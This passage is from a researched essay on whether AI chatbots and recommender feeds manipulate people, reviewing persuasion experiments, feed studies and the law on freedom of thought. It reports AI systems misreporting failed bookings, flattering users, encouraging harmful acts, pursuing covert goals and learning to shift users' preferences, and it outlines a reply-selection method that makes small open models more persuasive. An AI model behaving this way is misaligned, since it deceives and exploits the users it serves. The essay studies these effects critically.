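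The method of choosing between replies worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had argued with people whose opinions they measured before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
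4. The predictor scored them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, and many models that size run on a laptop. A campaign that can't afford to train a large model could therefore still build a strongly persuasive one, without the safeguards a commercial developer might impose.

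The researchers also tried eight instructions, most based on theories of persuasion. For example, they asked the model to tell stories or to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, while moral recasting did worse than saying "Be as persuasive as you can". When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change.

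The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in effect across all the conditions. It is less certain that the claims caused the change, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, also suggests that claims matter, based on separate experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models in those experiments persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues.

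### Why studies disagree about personal data

An effect of 0.43 points is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will tailor irresistible arguments to each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to support that fear. The researchers arranged 600 ten-minute debates with 900 participants on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

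Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated humans without such data. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale. Relative to the same baseline, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher with GPT-4 without the data and 15.7 per cent lower with humans who had it, but either difference could easily have been due to chance.

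Because of a calculation error, the original article also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) put the advantage at 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, which is not statistically significant. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data outperformed humans still stands, but the experiment does not prove that personal data made the difference, as many people have taken it to.

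With the correction, the two studies conflict much less. Only 150 people debated a GPT-4 that had their personal details and 150 debated one that did not, so the experiment could not show whether the details had no effect or more than doubled the odds. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to estimate the benefit of personalisation at between 0.22 and 0.64 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, but Hackenburg and colleagues did find one, with a much larger sample.

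"Personalisation" also means different things in different studies. Salvi and colleagues supplied six demographic facts about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on a longer list. The experiments on personality-matched adverts varied the style of the pitch, and one outcome was how much people would pay for a phone. Matching style to personality may help sell a phone without helping to change people's minds about immigration.

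More importantly, a chatbot with no prior data about Ines can still respond to what she tells it. The comparison in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments therefore shows only that prior data seems to add little once someone is already talking. It doesn't show what the data can do before the conversation, as a company decides whom to approach and when. The storage company used its inference about Ines to choose Sunday night, and none of these experiments tested timing.

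### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent met that threshold.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent otherwise, even though the instruction emphasised high-quality facts. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Choosing the most persuasive replies made the open models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one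 but 12.5 points less accurate.

The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations under these conditions contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across the experiments, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

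However, the persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict a larger effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. So the trade-off reflects how people have tended to build these systems. Developers could probably avoid much of it, but they have no reason to try if they measure only changed opinions.

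An argument like this is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation in the narrower senses of those words. Like persuasion, it consists of claims that the listener can weigh and reject. But she hears more than 25 claims in around nine minutes, nearly three a minute, which is too fast to check them. If over a third are wrong, some of what she weighs is not a reason at all. Under Noggle's early account, this is trickery only if somebody knew that the claims were false. Klenk's account fits better, since he calls an influence manipulative when the influencer picks whatever works without caring whether it reveals reasons. Software that writes 12 replies and sends the one with the highest predicted effect does this on behalf of whoever set it up, even if the reply is true.

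### An experiment on manipulation itself

Most of this research measures how much AI conversation changes people's beliefs and choices without identifying how it does so. Akbulut and colleagues at Google tried to measure the amount of change and the means separately. They define manipulation as persuasion, in the broad sense, that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. Their main examples are exploiting biases and misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny.

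On this definition, manipulation always involves what they call process harm, because it subverts someone's deliberation whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is bad for her. For process harm, the researchers counted how often the model used eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging another group
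- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

For outcomes, they measured changes in belief and willingness to act, although their ethical rules meant that nobody could come to real harm.

The 10,101 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to favour one of two investment funds, and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The remaining third also talked to Gemini, which again had a covert goal but was explicitly instructed to use manipulative cues.

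Each participant did one of three tasks. In the policy task, people discussed an issue such as police use of facial recognition, and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake part of their real bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The shares below come from the researchers' counts.

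| | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted side: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the promoted side: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the promoted side: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows cover only people who began on the other side. The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows how much more influence a conversation had than the cards did, and the conversation's total influence was larger. The model's advantage was greatest in finance. In policy, it changed opinions and led more people to sign petitions, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, and the model told to manipulate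 did only a little better. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective.

Telling Gemini to manipulate people made it use many more manipulative cues. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a covert goal. Outcomes hardly differed between the two versions. The three-point gap in how many people switched sides on policy could easily be due to chance, as could all the differences in money, signatures and requests for advice.

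Some cues may have been counterproductive. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. Gemini might, for example, have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of cues they tested.

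Almost every comparison between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing belief but more likely to commit to an action or to give money. Research in this field has mostly tested Americans and Britons and mostly asked about beliefs, so its findings may not apply to people elsewhere or to what people do.

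### Why the size of an effect does not settle the question

The finance result is the largest in the table, but it could also involve the least manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have let people get further into the technical details than the cards did, and someone who moves her money after coming to understand the risks has not obviously been manipulated.

A practice can also be manipulative when its effect is small. In the health task, Gemini had instructions to play on people's guilt and fear, and almost nobody paid more as a result. If manipulation occurs only when it succeeds, as Susser and colleagues think, then little manipulation occurred, but the practice was still manipulative.

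Which of Akbulut and colleagues' groups were manipulated depends on the philosophical definition used. By the study's own measure, Gemini given only a covert goal was mostly not manipulative, since more than nine in ten of its replies on policy contained no manipulative cue, such as a guilt trip. But it was pushing people towards one option without telling them, and on the finance and policy tasks they rated it between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective. If manipulation is hidden influence, then pursuing the covert goal was itself manipulation, at least of the participants who believed they were getting a fair account, and counting cues misses it.

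A more direct way to investigate the boundary is to ask whether people reach the opinions that good deliberation would have led them to. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares opinion changes after a conversation with an AI to those in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conversations moved opinions in broadly the same direction as the polls. This is some evidence that the models weren't manipulating people, but it doesn't prove it, because people can reach a sensible view for bad reasons, and Renzo's definition of manipulation explicitly includes that case.

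### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask for a debate. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom choose an everyday question and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive that worked against the user. For example, if a user asked "Should I start investing?", the model might try to convince her that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. In other conversations, the model had a benevolent hidden aim or no hidden aim. Some models also received a profile of the user.

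Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average in one direction or the other, but the median change was close to zero and changes varied widely between people.

The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the transcripts. The scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs had moved, except for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of just 0.14. This agrees with the Gemini experiment, where the model used far more cues without having much more effect. A regulator could search transcripts for guilt trips, which may be worth stopping anyway, but would learn little about which conversations had changed people's minds.

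Predicting the change directly worked better. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcript, the belief in question and the person's starting rating, and asked for the final rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, although a typical prediction was off by 14 to 17 points. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only one model. GPT-4o achieved the highest correlation, 0.54, on conversations with a harmful incentive and a user profile, perhaps because the steering was more obvious there.

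Shen and colleagues want such predictions for auditing, so that a developer could find the conversations most likely to have changed someone's beliefs. Predictions of belief change can also be used to produce it, as they were in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where software used them to choose between 12 replies. Like the storage company's mood detector, that software did not need to be very accurate to be useful.

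The researchers measured all of these beliefs straight after the conversation, and nobody knows how many of the changes lasted a week. The influence may therefore be less durable than the figures suggest. The researchers also avoided extreme or high-stakes harms, so the figures may understate what the influence could do to someone in real trouble.

### Do warnings help?

In Carrella and colleagues' experiments, telling people that an advert matched their personality did not make it less persuasive. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings about chatbots helped people resist a model's attempts to change their opinion. Some participants saw a general warning beforehand, and in the second experiment some also learned the model's specific motives.

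Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger kind of disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone towards risky decisions when they wanted help managing money. After the third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be influencing the reader and what incentive it might serve.

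The disclosures reduced the shift in beliefs towards the model's aim by 78 per cent, from 15.3 points to 3.3. People who saw them also trusted the model's intentions much less, although their intention to act on the advice fell by a smaller amount. Most of their resistance was evidently unspoken, since under 5 per cent of their messages challenged the model's motives, while 28 per cent disputed the content and about 40 per cent simply carried on the conversation.

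These disclosures probably worked better than the advert warnings because an adviser's hidden interest is a good reason to doubt the advice. They also came during the conversation, phrase by phrase, when people could still use them.

The experiment also included something close to Christman's test of whether a person would disown a desire after learning where it came from. At the end, the researchers told everyone the purpose of the model's advice. Both groups then thought less of the advice, and on three of the five questions the drop was larger among people who had not seen the disclosures. This is better evidence of manipulation than the 15.3 points, because it suggests that some of these people had relied on the advice only because they did not know its purpose.

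Reducing an influence does not always protect people, though. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that academic economists share, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. They were on their guard, and many of them kept a mistaken belief as a result. Smith and colleagues did not test their disclosures on an honest adviser, so it is unclear how often the disclosures would put people off good advice.

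The disclosures also depended on information an outsider would not have. Before each reply, the model wrote down which tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface displayed them. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs. Ines therefore could not count on a browser extension to identify the tactics for her. The storage company could tell her what instructions its chatbot had, but it would also be trying to sell her the subscription.

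## Can a feed or chatbot manipulate people when nobody intends it to?

A company can only disclose an aim that somebody there knows about. The storage company's software could have arrived at Ines's Sunday-night message just by learning what sells and when, without anybody deciding to exploit her low moods.

Anyone who calls this manipulation has to show that ordinary training can lead software to change or exploit people even when nobody instructs it to. They also have to explain how manipulation can happen when nobody intends it.

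### How counting clicks can reward changing the user

In an invented example, a feed shows a user one item in each of ten sessions. She clicks item A 60 per cent of the time, however often she has seen it. She clicks item B 50 per cent of the time at first, and each showing adds 5 percentage points, up to 90 per cent.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
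| Always show A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Always show B | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 7.2 |

A system that maximises the next click shows A every time, for an expected 6.0 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks shows B every time, for an expected 7.2. The second system gets fewer clicks in the first two sessions but more than makes up for this from the fourth onwards. By the end, the user likes B much more than she did at the start, and this change produces the extra clicks.

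The click count does not show whether the change is good for her. B could be jazz or videos claiming that her neighbours are plotting against her. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values.

The system's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. A and B tie at 3.0 clicks over five sessions, so a system that planned only four sessions ahead would stay with A. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that YouTube, Meta and other companies seemed to be considering training their feeds for long-term results. One original reason was to reduce clickbait, which gets a click now but annoys people later. Training for long-term results would also give a feed more opportunity to gain from shifting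 what people like.

A system that optimises only for the next click can still end up showing B. If it sometimes picks an item at random to gather data, three showings raise B to 65 per cent, and from then on B is the better choice for the next click too. A company that tests two versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with more clicks will also tend to keep the one that shows B, even though neither the staff nor the software planned to change anybody.

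### What simulations have shown

A preference shift is a change in what a user likes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied such shifts in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards.

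They represented a user's tastes as an arrow, *u*, and each item as an arrow, *x*. Engagement with an item was the product *u·x*, which is high when the arrows point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. At each of ten steps, the user chose from a list of items, and her tastes then drifted towards what she expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

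The researchers then scored the items users chose in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They treated a random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Value of the chosen items | Trained for the next step | Trained for the long run | Long run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
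| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31 per cent, using items that users would initially have valued at roughly nothing. The next-step system also pushed their tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

In the last column, the researchers added the second and third scores to the reward, so the software was penalised for moving users too far from where they began or would otherwise have gone. This largely prevented the shift, but engagement was almost 30 per cent lower. The researchers call that loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

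In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the problem more precisely. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations could not change users' preferences. This definition separates a feed that changes people as a means of getting clicks from one that changes them only as a side effect.

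Their simulation had left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources and five users, each of whom received 30 recommendations. A strongly left-wing user began by clicking 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Each right-wing article she saw made her more likely to click left-wing ones afterwards, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The software learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify a user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked them. In the second half, it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It treated right-wing users the same way in reverse, but not the centrist, whom its recommendations could not polarise.

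A much simpler program recommended ten articles at random, then kept recommending whichever source had got the most clicks. It did about as well as the trained software, so tampering was not necessary for a good result, yet training repeatedly produced it.

Both studies used simulated users, so no real person's opinions changed. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which long-run training would lead the software to shift preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. The simulations show that if people can be influenced in these ways, software can discover and exploit that. Finding out whether people can be requires experiments on real feeds.

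### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports one that replaced some users' usual ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not measurably change.

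*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that cut the content some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes. These users saw more from the other side as a result, and it did not polarise them, which counts against the mechanism that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation.

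Ranking may still have political effects despite these null results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may influence what people post, and that switching some users to another feed leaves this influence in place for everyone. In the same study, Twitter users reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading individual tweets chosen by the platform's engagement ranking than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. These reactions were immediate and may not have lasted.

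*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation for the null results. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

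Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or their well-being.

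The asymmetry probably arose because people followed conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and these accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. In the ten-session example, the user would still like B if the feed went back to showing A. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The result is based on about 1,200 people and seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

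The shift could have happened without anyone intending it. The algorithm favoured posts that attract likes and comments, and it showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists. We cannot tell from the experiment whether conservative posts did well because they were engaging or because someone at X wanted them to. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences cannot be the whole explanation.

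*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 election campaign, after three days without changes. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Moving these posts down made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people 2.48 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards showed no effect on emotions.

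About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most people whose feelings shifted because of a different ordering of posts would have had no reason to suspect it.

The changes made no significant difference to time spent, likes or reposts. If partisan hostility doesn't raise engagement, making people hostile would do little to improve the results of a system trained on engagement, at least within a week. The system could still make people hostile as a side effect of promoting political posts, which got more engagement than other posts. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile.

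The longest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether alternative feeds could do better than the normal ones on Facebook, Reddit and X. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and another added news from reliable sources.

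Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, which narrowed the gap between users' warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones saw the ordinary feed there.

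Real feeds can therefore change people's feelings and opinions, though usually only a little and sometimes not at all. The simulated feeds learned to change people because doing so got more clicks, but none of these experiments shows a real feed learning to do the same. Outsiders would find that hard to test because they would need to retrain the platform's software.

### Chatbots trained on approval

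A chatbot's developer can train it on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

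The model learned different tactics in different settings:

- **Therapy:** it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users rewarded support.
- **Booking travel:** when the booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** it left out the dangers of a harmful action that a user was considering.
- **Politics:** it agreed with users' opinions, however extreme.

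In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. A developer who checked 50 random conversations would expect to find one with a vulnerable user.

The researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in safety training barely changed the model's behaviour in the therapy setting but improved its test scores.

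No real people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. But a few real users in a hundred could plausibly reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human approval led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. That May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that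 limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

The update included several changes, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible. But it shows that a company can make a chatbot more manipulative while trying to make it more helpful, and that users' immediate approval is a poor check because people tend to approve of flattery.

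*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies for such behaviour, using 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern. Other language models judged the replies. On average, 48 per cent of replies contained the pattern that the prompt was meant to elicit. The rate was 13 per cent for sycophancy and 77 per cent for "user retention", meaning attempts to form a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, these are not rates for ordinary conversations. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

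Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. GPT-4 did so in 64 per cent of the relevant replies and Mistral 7B in 1 per cent. The difference could also arise if the text GPT-4 learned from praised OpenAI's models more often. Counting replies cannot show what anyone intended, and neither can the fact that a companion app pleads with a user not to leave.

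The experiments of 2026 address only part of the question. Shen and colleagues, and later Smith and colleagues, showed that a chatbot with a hidden aim can shift real people's beliefs, but the researchers had given it that aim. The Gemini experiment by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer to unintended manipulation. The model had also been given a covert goal, but it sometimes used manipulative cues without being asked to.

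### Must someone mean it?

Many definitions of manipulation, including Susser and colleagues' and Noggle's early one, require an intention. If software has no intentions, it cannot manipulate anyone by these definitions, though people can use it to manipulate others. The requirement has some appeal, because a landslide that frightens a walker off a path changes her mind without giving her a reason, yet we would not say it manipulated her.

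But requiring intent makes the Sunday-night message manipulative only if somebody at the company thought of exploiting low moods. Ines gets the same message at the same hour, with the same effect, whether a manager chose the timing or the software found it. The requirement also gives managers a reason not to find out what their software is doing.

As Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper, Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it. Klenk's account, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether a method reveals reasons, has a similar result. The storage company meant to sell subscriptions and let its software use whatever worked, so on either view it can be a manipulator without having planned the message.

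Klenk's account is less helpful when applied to the software itself, because no software cares about anybody's reasons. It makes more sense to ask whether the company cares, and this shows in what its staff measure and what they do about the results. If they track how many people regret subscribing and stop sending messages that lead to regret, they are not careless, even if they use the same software as a company that counts only sales.

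Carroll and colleagues focus instead on the system, and identify four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an **incentive** to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. A system trained to maximise total clicks over ten sessions has this incentive, unlike one trained to maximise only the next click. The incentive alone is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. But it is the feature a developer can most easily change, for example by adding a penalty to the reward.

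They attribute **intent** to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness. One way to test for intent is to change the world and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a developer retrains the ten-session system with a user on whom B never grows, and it now shows A, then the change in the first user was the reason it showed her B. The reasoning a chatbot writes out before it replies is weaker evidence of a plan, because it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Williams and colleagues examined this reasoning in their trained model and found that it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes alongside a plan to deceive the user.

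**Covertness** is close to the hiddenness that Susser and colleagues require, and Carroll and colleagues also think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, an influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. But someone who knows that a feed is designed to keep her scrolling, resents it and scrolls on anyway can still close the app, so she is not necessarily being coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

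**Harm** depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes are for the worse. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users. A platform could ask how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. In the ten-session example, the user will probably approve of B after the last session, because by then she likes it. Asking before the first session avoids this problem, but people are often glad to have tastes they would once have rejected. Asking at both times is more informative than asking only once, and a platform should at least worry if the user says no both times.

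How much intention matters depends on why one is asking. It isn't needed to decide whether a practice should stop. If a feed or chatbot reliably gets results by exploiting how people decide, it damages their decisions just as much whether or not anybody planned it, and "manipulation" is a reasonable word for this. Deciding whom to blame requires more information, including what people at the company knew and could have found out. Partly for this reason, laws differ on whether purpose or effect counts.

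### Who is responsible?

Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe even when it behaves unpredictably. This seems right. Suppose an employer pays sales staff only by commission, never asks how they sell, and one of them starts targeting confused pensioners. The employer did not intend this, but is still responsible for creating the incentive and failing to check. The salesman shares the blame because he could have refused, but software cannot share blame, so all of the responsibility stays with people.

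Who is responsible depends on what each person controlled and knew. At a large platform, one team may choose the measure that the software maximises, another may see early signs of trouble, and a manager may decide to release the product anyway. Each can truthfully say they never meant to manipulate anyone, but the company as a whole chose the measure and could have changed it.

What a company could have foreseen also changes over time. In 2015, a developer might not have expected training on users' approval to produce flattery. After Williams and colleagues' experiments and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, a developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings and does not test for flattery is careless. The same applies to a small firm that downloads an open model and trains it on its customers' ratings, even though another company built the model.

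Users are less responsible. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply has a small influence on the next version but can't see the combined effect of millions of such ratings. The storage company can see the combined effect of its software's messages in its own records. If customers who subscribe on Sunday nights cancel far more often than those who subscribe on Tuesday mornings, its staff have good reason to check what the software has been sending customers.

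## How does human rights law separate coercion of belief from persuasion?

If the storage company's staff never look into those Sunday-night sales, Ines might ask whether the company has violated her human rights, most obviously her freedom of thought. That right is one of the strongest on paper, but courts have hardly ever applied it, and the most useful cases concern missionaries in Greece.

### The treaty texts

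The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 18(1). This includes the freedom to have a religion or belief and to manifest it through worship, observance, practice and teaching. Article 18(2) prohibits "coercion which would impair" anyone's freedom to hold or take up the religion or belief they choose. Article 19(1) adds a right to hold opinions without interference.

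The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides complaints under it. Its Article 9 opens much like Article 18 and expressly includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief, but it has no separate paragraph on coercion.

| Provision | What it protects | May a state limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 18 | Thought, conscience, and having a religion or belief | No |
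| Covenant, Article 18 | Manifesting a religion or belief | Yes, by law and where necessary, for example to protect other people's rights |
| Covenant, Article 19 | Holding opinions | No |
| Covenant, Article 19 | Expression | Yes, on similar conditions |
| Convention, Article 9 | Thought, conscience and religion as inner convictions | No |
| Convention, Article 9 | Manifesting a religion or belief | Yes, on similar conditions |
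| Convention, Article 10 | Holding opinions, and giving and receiving information and ideas | Yes, on similar conditions |

### The forum internum

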